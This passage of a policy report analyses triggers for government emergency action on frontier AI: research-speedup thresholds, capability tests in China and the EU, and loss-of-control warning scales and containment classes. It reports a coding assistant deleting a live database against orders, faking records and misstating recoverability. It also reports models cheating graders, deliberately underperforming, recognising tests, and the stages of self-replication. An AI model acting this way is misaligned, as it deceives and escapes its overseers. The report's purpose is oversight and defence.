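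METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Whether it has depends on how much of the speedup is due to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI caused a little over half of the increase, AI alone accounts for a speedup of just over 1.5 times. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a company report on where Anthropic stands relative to its policy.

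The April 2025 version of OpenAI's frontier safety policy sets two thresholds for self-improvement. A model counts as "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It counts as "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains this pace for several months. A lasting threefold speedup would cross Anthropic's threshold but not meet OpenAI's fivefold condition.

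In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that can handle well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities. The claim is about the length and difficulty of tasks, so converting it into a speedup would require knowing how much of OpenAI's research consists of such tasks.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

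If a company's research pace doubled once and stayed there, that would be much less dangerous than a speedup that keeps growing. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish these cases. They define acceleration as self-sustaining if AI systems can keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

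Their model is a loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. Three numbers determine the strength of the loop:

- r, the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort;
- e, the percentage gain in research effort from a 1% gain in AI capability;
- c, the percentage gain in AI capability from a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency.

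The acceleration sustains itself if

r × e × c > 1.

If the product is 0.5, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and the gains shrink toward zero. If the product is above 1, each round of improvement is larger than the one before. Full automation of research does not guarantee a product above 1, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

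Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they put the actual gain at around 9% per point since coding agents appeared, or about 60% of what the loop needs. They call the calculation rough and add that the gain seems to have been rising.

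This estimate is compatible with METR's finding that the pace has doubled. In the model, if staff and compute keep growing at their usual rates, a loop with a strength of 0.6 eventually makes progress 2.5 times as fast as it would be without the loop (1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5). A loop too weak to run away could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold of 2.

The loop might also exceed 1 only briefly, in which case an alarm would be false. AI may speed up some parts of research but not others, and the slower parts then hold back the rest. Some improvements also have low limits. If software uses half of a chip's potential, for example, better software can at most double its efficiency. An alarm would also be false if acceleration stayed confined to tasks that computers can check easily, such as optimising code, and left most of the economy unchanged. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found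 acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but none on a fourth that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools.

Chan and colleagues consider what would happen after AI took over all AI research. They assume that doubling the efficiency of algorithms would then double the research workforce, so e × c equals 1 and only r matters. Estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but one of the 90% ranges runs from 0.38 to 2.7. These estimates come from years in which compute also grew quickly, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better algorithms may have needed more chips. If experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that a software-driven explosion is impossible.

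Under central estimates and with no other bottlenecks, algorithmic efficiency first takes about 4.5 months to double, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After roughly 17 months, progress is ten times as fast, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes five weeks.

In the same calculation, the pace doubles after a little over nine months and reaches ten times its starting level between seven and eight months later. Less than two months after that, the formula gives infinite progress, which is physically impossible. In this model, a trigger set at double the starting pace leaves a government most of a year before its options become very limited, while one set at ten times leaves weeks. Today's doubling at Anthropic differs from the one in the model because people still supervise the work and do much of it.

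### What governments would measure and prepare

Chan and colleagues want governments to obtain better data before anyone has to decide whether to call a halt. The group includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They argue that existing reporting laws either poorly cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators developers must report.

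They propose that developers send standard reports to governments and outside auditors. To show whether an intelligence explosion is likely, developers would report how much compute, data and slow or hard-to-automate tasks limit their progress. Data on how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research would help to estimate r. Cunningham and colleagues made a similar request and found no public data on how much compute developers use to run AI for research.

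Some of the reports would cover the share of research contributions that AI produces and how quickly algorithms become more efficient, to help detect the start of an explosion. Others would cover how a company decides to give its internal AI systems a larger role, who oversees those systems when they influence important research decisions, and what has gone wrong. Chan and colleagues also suggest having systems independently evaluated before a company uses them internally, and consider placing outside auditors within some companies.

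Chan and colleagues recommend that governments meanwhile prepare emergency plans for several scenarios of extreme AI progress, including loss of control, sudden damage to the labour market and international instability. Officials would work with developers and data-centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research workloads without cutting off a whole site. They could also cap how far capabilities may rise within a given period, require the riskiest automated research to run on isolated networks, and rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow every company except one it favours.

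The paper sets no threshold for activating these plans. A note in it leaves a precise definition of an intelligence explosion to future work, so the gap that Wasil and colleagues left in 2024 was still unfilled two years later.

### Weighing the trigger

Of the five trigger variables, research speedup is the closest to the danger that Wasil and colleagues fear most. If an AI system discovered an algorithm that made later research faster, a measure of speedup would reflect it, but a count of operations would not. Measuring speedup could also give warning before any single model fails a safety test, which matters if the models that eventually fail arrive in quick succession.

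AI research speedup is also the variable that governments are least able to measure from outside. Anthropic says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside companies. METR's report illustrates the problem. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had been steady apart from one jump, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Even specialists missed it. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

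Access does not fully solve this, because the developer also decides what others may see. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need in order to judge whether the acceleration will continue. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show competitors how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument against publication, but a much weaker one against showing the analysis to a government that can keep it secret. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees', Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

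Definitions leave further room for dispute. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, shows that Anthropic's measured acceleration was either 1.86 or 4.28 times, depending on when the faster trend is taken to start. The first figure is below Anthropic's threshold and the second is more than double it. A company that wanted to avoid an alarm could choose the start date that gives the lower figure, or attribute more of the gain to its new chips, without falsifying anything.

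A twofold speedup is therefore a good reason to demand data, send in evaluators and prepare the means of stopping a run, but a poor reason to halt development within 48 hours. On METR's central estimate, Anthropic has already reached the bottom of the range that Wasil and colleagues gave for their first generation of AI, which is still controllable. A halt needs stronger evidence, such as a speedup that keeps growing while the people in charge understand less and less of the research. Waiting for a tenfold speedup would be a mistake, because by then even a competent government might need more time to act than it had left.

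Before developers report any figures, a numerical version of this trigger would have to specify the baseline period, the capability index and the method for isolating AI's contribution. It would also have to count unreleased models because, based on the evidence from Anthropic, a rule that covered only public models might have detected no lasting acceleration.

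## Capability tests: China's emergency guidelines and a proposal to extend them

Faster research brings dangerous abilities sooner. Dangerous-capability evaluations test for those abilities directly, one model at a time. China is a useful case for studying them as a trigger because it already has a national emergency plan that mentions AI, as well as official guidelines for AI emergencies. Both use mostly harm as the trigger. Zhang and colleagues propose adding capability tests so that part of the response starts earlier.

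### AI in the national plan

The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025. It covers sudden events that cause or might cause serious harm to society, which it divides into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and public security events. In the text published by Xinhua, *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, AI security appears only in the list of things that local governments and ministries must monitor for early signs of an emergency, so that officials can propose warnings and countermeasures. The plan does not name AI under any of the four types of event.

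Officials would therefore have to treat an AI emergency as one of the existing types. An AI-driven cyberattack fits easily, since the plan counts cybersecurity incidents as accidents and assigns the central cyberspace office to coordinate the response. An outbreak that someone caused with a model's help would presumably go to the National Health Commission. It is less clear who would take charge if a model had escaped its developer's control but had not yet caused any damage.

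The plan uses one scale for warnings and another for emergencies. Warnings run from blue through yellow and orange to red, according to how urgent the danger is, how it is developing and how much harm it could do. Officials can issue a warning when an event is about to happen or has become more likely, and can then suspend business or production if necessary. Emergencies run from "ordinary" through "relatively large" and "major" to "particularly major", mainly according to the harm to society and the area affected. The State Council, or a ministry it appoints, sets the criteria for both scales. The plan therefore allows for an AI trigger that applies before harm occurs, but does not set one.

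The organisation where an emergency occurs must try to contain it and report it to the local Party committee, government or responsible department, which checks the information and passes it upwards. Provincial leaders normally direct the response to emergencies in the two highest grades, city leaders to those in the third and county leaders to those in the lowest.

Two rules discourage officials from waiting for damage before acting. Officials must immediately report anything that could develop into one of the two highest grades, whatever its current grade, and they must decisively raise the response level for improbable but extreme events. Both rules could get an alarm to someone with authority sooner, but only once somebody has recognised that an event is under way.

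### Grading incidents by their effects

TC260 adopted its emergency guidelines for generative AI services on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025). The guidelines are meant for service providers and the government departments that handle incidents.

The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories from an existing national standard. LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) says these categories reflect causes and methods of attack as well as harm. They include breaches of content rules, data leaks and cyberattacks. The guidelines grade severity separately, based on consequences. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) lists three factors: the importance of the affected services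 and data, the seriousness of the business losses, and the harm to society.

The four severity levels have the same names as the grades in the national plan. A legal review, Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, gives serious violations of "core socialist values" and large data leaks as examples of incidents that are at least relatively large. The provider must report incidents of this kind to the competent authority immediately if any of these conditions holds:

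- five of them occur within 24 hours;
- they affect more than 10,000 users;
- they could have harmful effects on society.

Digital Policy Alert describes the rule more simply, with immediate reports for the three highest levels and routine reports for the lowest.

The response has four phases. The first is preparation, in which a provider sets up a response team, writes plans for each category and level of incident, and holds drills. The second is monitoring and early warning, which includes automatic alerts. Zhang and colleagues note that the guidelines recommend monitoring a model's inputs and outputs in real time. In the third phase, the provider assesses the incident, activates its plan, investigates, and restores and tests the service. The fourth phase is a review.

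Suppose a provider finds, before launch, that its new model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. The first two reporting conditions do not apply, because the model has no users yet, no data has leaked and no business has lost money. An official could stretch the third, about possible effects on society, to cover the finding, but only by calling a test result an incident. Real-time monitoring would not help either, because it only shows what people are already doing with a model.

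China's binding rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, have the same limit. In Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), the Cyberspace Administration of China defines an incident as something that harms networks, information systems, or their data and applications, and negatively affects the state, society or the economy. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) gives an example of the reporting threshold that involves the personal information of more than a million citizens.

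### Adding tests to the first two phases

Zhang and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the FAccT computing conference in June 2026, say they are more interested in preventing AI emergencies than in responding to them. They start from checks that Chinese providers already undergo. Under rules from August 2023, a company must register any public generative AI service that could influence public opinion, and the service must pass a security assessment before launch. A national standard from April 2025 lists 31 risks for assessors to consider, covering content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. A model could do well on all 31 and still be good at designing weapons.

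Zhang and colleagues propose two changes to registration. Providers already have to submit documents about their training data and their plans for monitoring the service, and they would also have to submit a frontier safety policy. The policy would name several thresholds above the model's current abilities and the extra safeguards the company would adopt at each one. The security assessment would also include tests for catastrophic risks, perhaps a set that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed.

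In China's emergency system, thresholds and planned safeguards are part of the prevention phase, while the tests are part of monitoring. The developer tests its models at set intervals and introduces the planned safeguards when a result reaches a threshold. The safeguards might escalate from stricter filters on what users can ask to a halt to deployment. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, and a year later the writer Holden Karnofsky described the general form of such promises as "if-then commitments". People can agree on these commitments even if they disagree about whether a danger is close.

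Some tests ask questions that require dangerous knowledge, and others give the model a task with many steps. Human uplift studies compare how well people do a dangerous task, or a safe substitute for one, with and without the model. If 10% of participants succeed using ordinary tools and 30% succeed when they also have the model, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Of these tests, uplift studies come closest to measuring the danger, because a model that only repeats what a search engine provides adds little risk. But they need many participants, which makes them a slow way to raise an alarm.

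There is some precedent in China. A February 2024 draft of TC260's security requirements told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. In November 2025, a government-affiliated research institute reported that it had rated two of 15 code-writing models high risk. Its concerns included how often people without expertise could use a model to produce complete attack code.

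Zhang and colleagues leave open who would set the thresholds. Regulators could impose them, at the risk of making the rules too rigid, or developers could choose their own, as California allows. The record of voluntary promises is a reason for at least some compulsion. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Eight had not done so by the end of 2025, including the three Chinese companies that Zhang and colleagues name. A separate survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published any results from risk evaluations.

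Registration applies only to services for the public, so a company could use a dangerous model internally for months before applying. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, and they cannot restrict access to copies that other people already hold. Testing before release is therefore especially important for open models, because the developer can do little if testers find afterwards that a model has crossed a threshold.

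### Yellow lines and red lines

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, published a voluntary framework that sets two thresholds for each danger. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, a yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model approaches one should add protection and oversight before going further. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to limits on further development or public release. In biology, a model crosses one red line if it lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. The framework recommends specific sets of questions to test for that ability.

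Two lines are useful only if they are far enough apart. Let i be the time between tests, p the time needed to put the red-line safeguards in place, and d the time in which the measured ability doubles. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the yellow line in one test, so nobody notices the crossing until the next. To leave enough time for the safeguards, the yellow line must be no higher than

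red line ÷ 2^((i + p) ÷ d).

METR's time horizon is a convenient example, although it measures general ability rather than a specific danger. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Suppose a regulator set a red line at 40 hours, or one working week, with tests every three months and another three months needed to prepare safeguards. If horizons doubled every four months, they could grow by a factor of about 2.8 in the six months before safeguards were ready, so the yellow line would have to be at about 14 hours.

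The Shanghai AI Laboratory reported its first results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). No model it tested had crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

### Tiers and trigger points in the EU

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, leaves more to the developer. Companies that sign it promise to write a safety framework with "systemic risk tiers" based on measurable capabilities. At least one tier must lie beyond what current models can do, and the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds its highest tier, which gives authorities time to prepare. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

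The Code also uses "trigger points" to mean the moments when a developer should run a quick evaluation. These can depend on training compute, the stage of development or how many people have access to the model. Reaching a trigger point starts a test, not an emergency response. Zhang and colleagues similarly propose that developers test at set intervals.

| Rule or proposal | What counts | Who sets the threshold | What crossing it sets off |
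|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 guidelines | Effects of an incident | TC260 | Report to the authority |
| Shanghai framework, yellow line | Capability | Framework's writers | More protection and oversight |
| Shanghai framework, red line | Capability | Framework's writers | Possible limits on development or release |
| EU Code, risk tier | Capability | Developer | Measures in the developer's framework |
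| EU Code, trigger point | Compute, stage or access | Developer | A quick evaluation |
| Zhang and colleagues | Capability | Developer or regulator | Safeguards planned in advance |

### When the result depends on the scoring

Zhang and colleagues compare capability tests to the seismic monitoring that gives early warning of earthquakes. But test results are less consistent than readings from seismometers in the same place. Two teams testing the same model can get very different results, depending largely on the tools and time they give it and how they score its answers.

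METR's June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are an extreme case. The model cheated on some tasks by finding ways to pass the automatic check without doing the work as intended. Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored these attempts. METR did not consider the figures robust.

The first figure, 11.3 hours, is below both the yellow line and the illustrative red line of 40 hours, while the other two are above the red line. One scoring rule would therefore put the model in the safe zone, and the others would put it past the point at which its developer should have stopped. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which equals about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

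None of the scoring rules is right for every purpose. If regulators fear that a model could carry out long research projects unaided, an attempt that only looks successful because the model cheated should count as a failure. If they fear that a model could get around restrictions, the cheating is evidence of the dangerous ability. A plan therefore has to set the scoring rule along with the threshold, before anyone knows the result. Otherwise a developer under commercial pressure can choose the rule afterwards.

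The test must also be hard enough. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so it could not measure a 40-hour threshold well. Evaluators would need to build longer tasks before such a threshold could be applied reliably, and keep building them as models improved.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from a user. Anti-scheming training cut the rate of these actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this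 awareness and more common when they reduced it, so some of the improvement may have come from better recognition of tests.

That experiment measured what models choose to do, whereas a capability threshold concerns what they can do. Recognition undermines a capability test only if the model then performs below its ability. Apollo Research's *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024) had already shown that this can happen. The researchers gave models an arithmetic test and a document stating that the developer would remove their arithmetic skills if they scored above 50%. Several models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, deliberately got answers wrong. The setting was artificial, but like a real capability trigger, it had a score, a threshold and a consequence that the model could read about.

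The problem appears to have grown since then. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

A high score on a capability test is therefore a stronger reason to raise an alarm than a low score is a reason not to. Once testers have ruled out cheating, a high score is good evidence that a model has an ability. A low score might mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers failed to bring it out, or that the model held back.

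### OpenAI's decision on Astra

In August and September 2026, a developer declared that one of its models had crossed a very high threshold. OpenAI's frontier safety policy has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. That version also required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

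On 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), the company paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations. It reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

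OpenAI made each of these decisions itself. Under the 2025 policy, an internal group of safety specialists reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. The policy produced escalation before the release, but the strongest measure was brief, and the threshold that once seemed to call for a halt led to a release with restrictions. This may have been reasonable if the safeguards were good enough, but an outside government would have had to judge them largely from OpenAI's own account.

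### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Defenders of capability thresholds can reasonably reply to the doubts about measurement that a developer can act before the tests are conclusive. OpenAI did so on 7 August. Anthropic had done the same in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. As Zhang and colleagues recount, Anthropic could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, so it activated the stronger protections as a precaution. These made the model's weights harder to steal and the model harder to trick into giving dangerous answers.

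Under a precautionary rule, a company acts when the highest plausible estimate of an ability exceeds the threshold, whereas an ordinary rule has it wait until the lowest plausible estimate does. With METR's figures for Sol, only the precautionary rule would set off the 40-hour alarm. The precautionary rule settles the argument over scoring without anyone having to decide which figure is correct. It also partly addresses the problem of models that hold back on tests, if the highest plausible estimate allows for hidden ability.

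The drawback is more false alarms. For Sol, the same rule would set off an alarm at any threshold up to 270 hours. As tests become too easy or less trustworthy, developers will find it harder to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, until every new model counts as having crossed it. False alarms are tolerable if the response is better security or narrower access, which are worth having anyway, but they would be much harder to defend if each crossing required a developer to stop work.

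Precaution also depends on a company's willingness to admit doubt. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. METR's policy director feared that without clear thresholds, risk could rise gradually and nobody would react.

Regulators could reduce this dependence by putting the burden of proof on the developer. Zhang and colleagues mention safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. Chinese officials could require a safety case at registration and treat an unconvincing one as a crossed threshold. The company would still run most of the tests, but officials would also judge whether the results ruled out dangerous capabilities.

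## Signs of lost control: RAND's report and the IST warning levels

Signs of lost control concern what a system does on its own, sometimes against its instructions, rather than what it can do when asked. In its July 2025 report, RAND applies the term "loss of control" only to autonomous, general-purpose systems, and to oversight failures with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

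Somani and colleagues name three warning signs that researchers have already found in advanced models: deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. In autonomous replication, a system copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running without human help. They worry that such abilities could let a more capable model evade oversight. But they find no consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control, or on which signs would give the best warning. Developers' safety frameworks also handle escalation differently, and there is no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

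For detection, the report recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for recognising it. Researchers would develop standard benchmarks, and governments would share more information, including by tracking computing resources. Compute tracking could serve a different purpose here than under a training cap. An escaped system has to run somewhere, so a record of large clusters would help officials look for it.

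Developers would write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly. Governments would consider compulsory reporting of risks and incidents, and would give developers' employees protected ways to raise concerns. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. The chance to stop it could therefore pass before any damage was visible.

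### Indications and warning

In a February 2026 paper, the Institute for Security and Technology tries to supply the missing scale. It borrows a method called indications and warning, which US intelligence analysts developed after the Second World War to anticipate threats such as missile launches. Analysts first list what an adversary would probably do before attacking. Each item on the list is called an indicator, and evidence that it is happening is called an indication.

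Tkeshelashvili and colleagues drew up seven indicators for AI, with help from a working group that included AI companies and safety researchers.

| Indicator | Behaviour | Signals to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursuing hidden goals while appearing to follow instructions | Missing or inconsistent records of reasoning, invented justifications |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people, or working with other AI systems, to escape controls | None |
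| Deception | Creating false beliefs by lying or leaving out key facts | Answers that differ between tests and real use, or between types of user |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | None |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, tools or human help beyond set limits | Unusual network connections, permission requests or data transfers |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training | Poor results in new settings, compliance that defeats a rule's purpose |
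| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less truthful or less safe | Unlogged changes to the model, unexpected shifts in its parameters |

The paper does not say who should collect these signals. Companies would hold most of them. A model's written reasoning and changes to its parameters would appear in the developer's records. The business using the model would be better able to notice strange permission requests or poor results, and a cloud provider might see unexpected connections.

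Manipulation may be the hardest to observe. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite research in which models learned to target vulnerable users, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. The models behaved normally with everyone else, so user complaints might be the only evidence.

The comparison with military intelligence has two weaknesses. An agency watching for a missile launch can use its own satellites, but a government using this list would depend largely on data from companies. Military analysts could also study how earlier wars began, whereas these indicators come from theory, experiments and smaller failures because nobody has yet observed a catastrophic loss of control over AI. The paper concedes that a real case might develop in ways nobody has foreseen.

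### From level 3 to level 4

The paper sorts the evidence into five levels above a baseline.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments, two or more indicators in one system, or signs growing more frequent or sophisticated |
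| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or behaviour that actively undermines safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Failed control mechanisms, ineffective corrections and large-scale harm |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, one of the paper's authors, explains that the move from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. At level 4 they may start to lose that ability, because the system may be hiding its actions or working against its safety mechanisms.

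Level 4 is therefore a poor place to begin an emergency response. By then, according to the paper, the systems may already be in large-scale use and may act faster than people can respond. If a plan requires time to gather experts and obtain legal authority, that work should start at level 3. The paper does not attach specific actions to any level, so readers have to make this choice themselves. It also does not identify the current level, and it was published before the agent incidents of summer 2026.

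### One incident on the scale

In 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the software. It had explicit and repeated instructions to make no changes. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that it then created more than 4,000 fake user records, which masked the deletion, and falsely claimed that the damage was irreversible. This delayed the recovery.

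As an isolated incident in real use, the case fits level 2, but the paper identifies three indicators in it: deception, self-preservation and scheming. Two indicators in one system point to level 3, and three in a single case point to level 4, as do concealment and measurable harm. The level 4 criteria also include widespread incidents, and the paper does not make clear how many criteria a case must meet. Verma's question about reversibility points to level 3 or below, because people quickly contained the incident.

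Part of the difficulty is that the scale measures both AI systems in general ("widespread incidents") and single events ("three or more indicators in a single case"). A government would need a separate scale for each, just as health officials grade an epidemic separately from one patient's condition.

The grade also depends on whether one interprets the assistant's behaviour as lying to avoid correction or as simply producing a plausible but false answer about recovery. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem with laboratory studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, cautioning that apparent deception may be pattern matching in response to artificial prompts. Officials could avoid much of this argument by grading the observable facts that the assistant broke an explicit instruction, falsified records and delayed the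 repair.

### Grading by damage

Whether the deletion counts as a loss of control depends on which official definition is used. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, compare two. The EU's Code of Practice refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which would cover the deletion. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, which would exclude it.

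To bring some order to this, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They distinguish three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as possible, as with human extinction.

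The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in economic damage. That figure comes from the US government's 2011 threshold for treating a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. The database deletion would almost certainly be Deviation. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that each degree calls for different legal duties and responses, and that confusing them could lead governments to overreact to small failures and underprepare for large ones.

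The scheme has two dimensions. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Stix and colleagues convert the estimated cost of each scenario to a score from 0 to 100:

100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

A cost of $550 trillion scores 100, and the $1.4 billion line scores 62. The scale is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in cost adds about seven points.

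The severity and persistence scores use the same cost estimate, so they are always equal and the second adds no information. A separate persistence score could give an emergency plan earlier warning, because a system that had just copied itself to unknown computers could already be hard to stop even if it had not yet cost anyone anything. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion, so none of them is an example of an event near the threshold.

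### Grading by response

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) classifies incidents by the containment they require. It covers only catastrophic incidents, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If control cannot be regained, an emergency response comes too late, and governments can only make such incidents less likely in advance, for example by giving people physical control over power supplies.

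The extremely costly cases are either adversarial or accidental. In an adversarial case, an AI system intentionally works against human control. An accidental case might involve many systems interacting too fast for people to supervise, though none intends to escape. Both kinds have three classes of containment.

| Class | Adversarial case | Accidental case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems | Automatic off switches, human approval at set points |
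| 1 | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting of national networks |
| 2 | Shutdown of power and industrial production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

Accidental cases call for circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall too quickly. In adversarial cases, officials should take deliberate steps and keep them in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone. If they reconnect the network too soon, a hidden copy of the system could start up again.

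This distinction is useful for choosing a response, but less useful for deciding when to respond. Class 1, for instance, consists of incidents serious enough to justify significant restrictions on infrastructure, so an official deciding whether to impose them needs other evidence. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework. Early in an incident, it may also be impossible to tell an adversary from an accident. In one of the accidental scenarios, systems together act like an adversary although none of them has a plan.

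The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on the class. At Class 0 it might shut down one data centre for a while, but at Class 2, cutting power could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

### Testing for autonomous replication

Autonomous replication is the clearest candidate for a trigger in this group, because an unauthorised copy either exists or does not. Identifying scheming or deception requires a judgement about what a system is trying to do, and drift happens gradually.

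Scientists at an IDAIS meeting in Beijing in March 2024 also set a red line that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In a 2025 statement from Shanghai, which Stix and colleagues quote, IDAIS participants warned more generally of AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control".

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built RepliBench, a benchmark for replication. Its 86 tasks cover four stages: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of the developer's systems, installing the model on new computers, and staying there for a long time. When the institute first tested five leading models with RepliBench, it found no credible threat of replication. The models succeeded at many of the components but had trouble with the identity checks that businesses run on new customers.

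Success rates on the component tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to the UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute cautions that it has seen these improvements only in controlled, simplified environments.

A 60% success rate on components does not mean a 60% chance of replication, because a system has to get through every stage. If it had a 60% chance at each of the four stages, and the stages were independent, its chance of completing them all would be

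0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13.

At 5% per stage, the chance would be about 1 in 160,000. By this rough measure, two years of progress raised the risk from negligible to considerable. A system that could make ten separate attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once, though each failure would give someone an opportunity to notice.

A model that succeeded 80% of the time at three stages and never at the fourth would also average 60%, but it could not replicate, so a threshold based on these tests should depend on the weakest stage. The UK AI Security Institute explains that a model that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but success on all of them would not prove that it can. The benchmark is therefore better suited to supporting a developer's claim that a model is safe than to raising an alarm.

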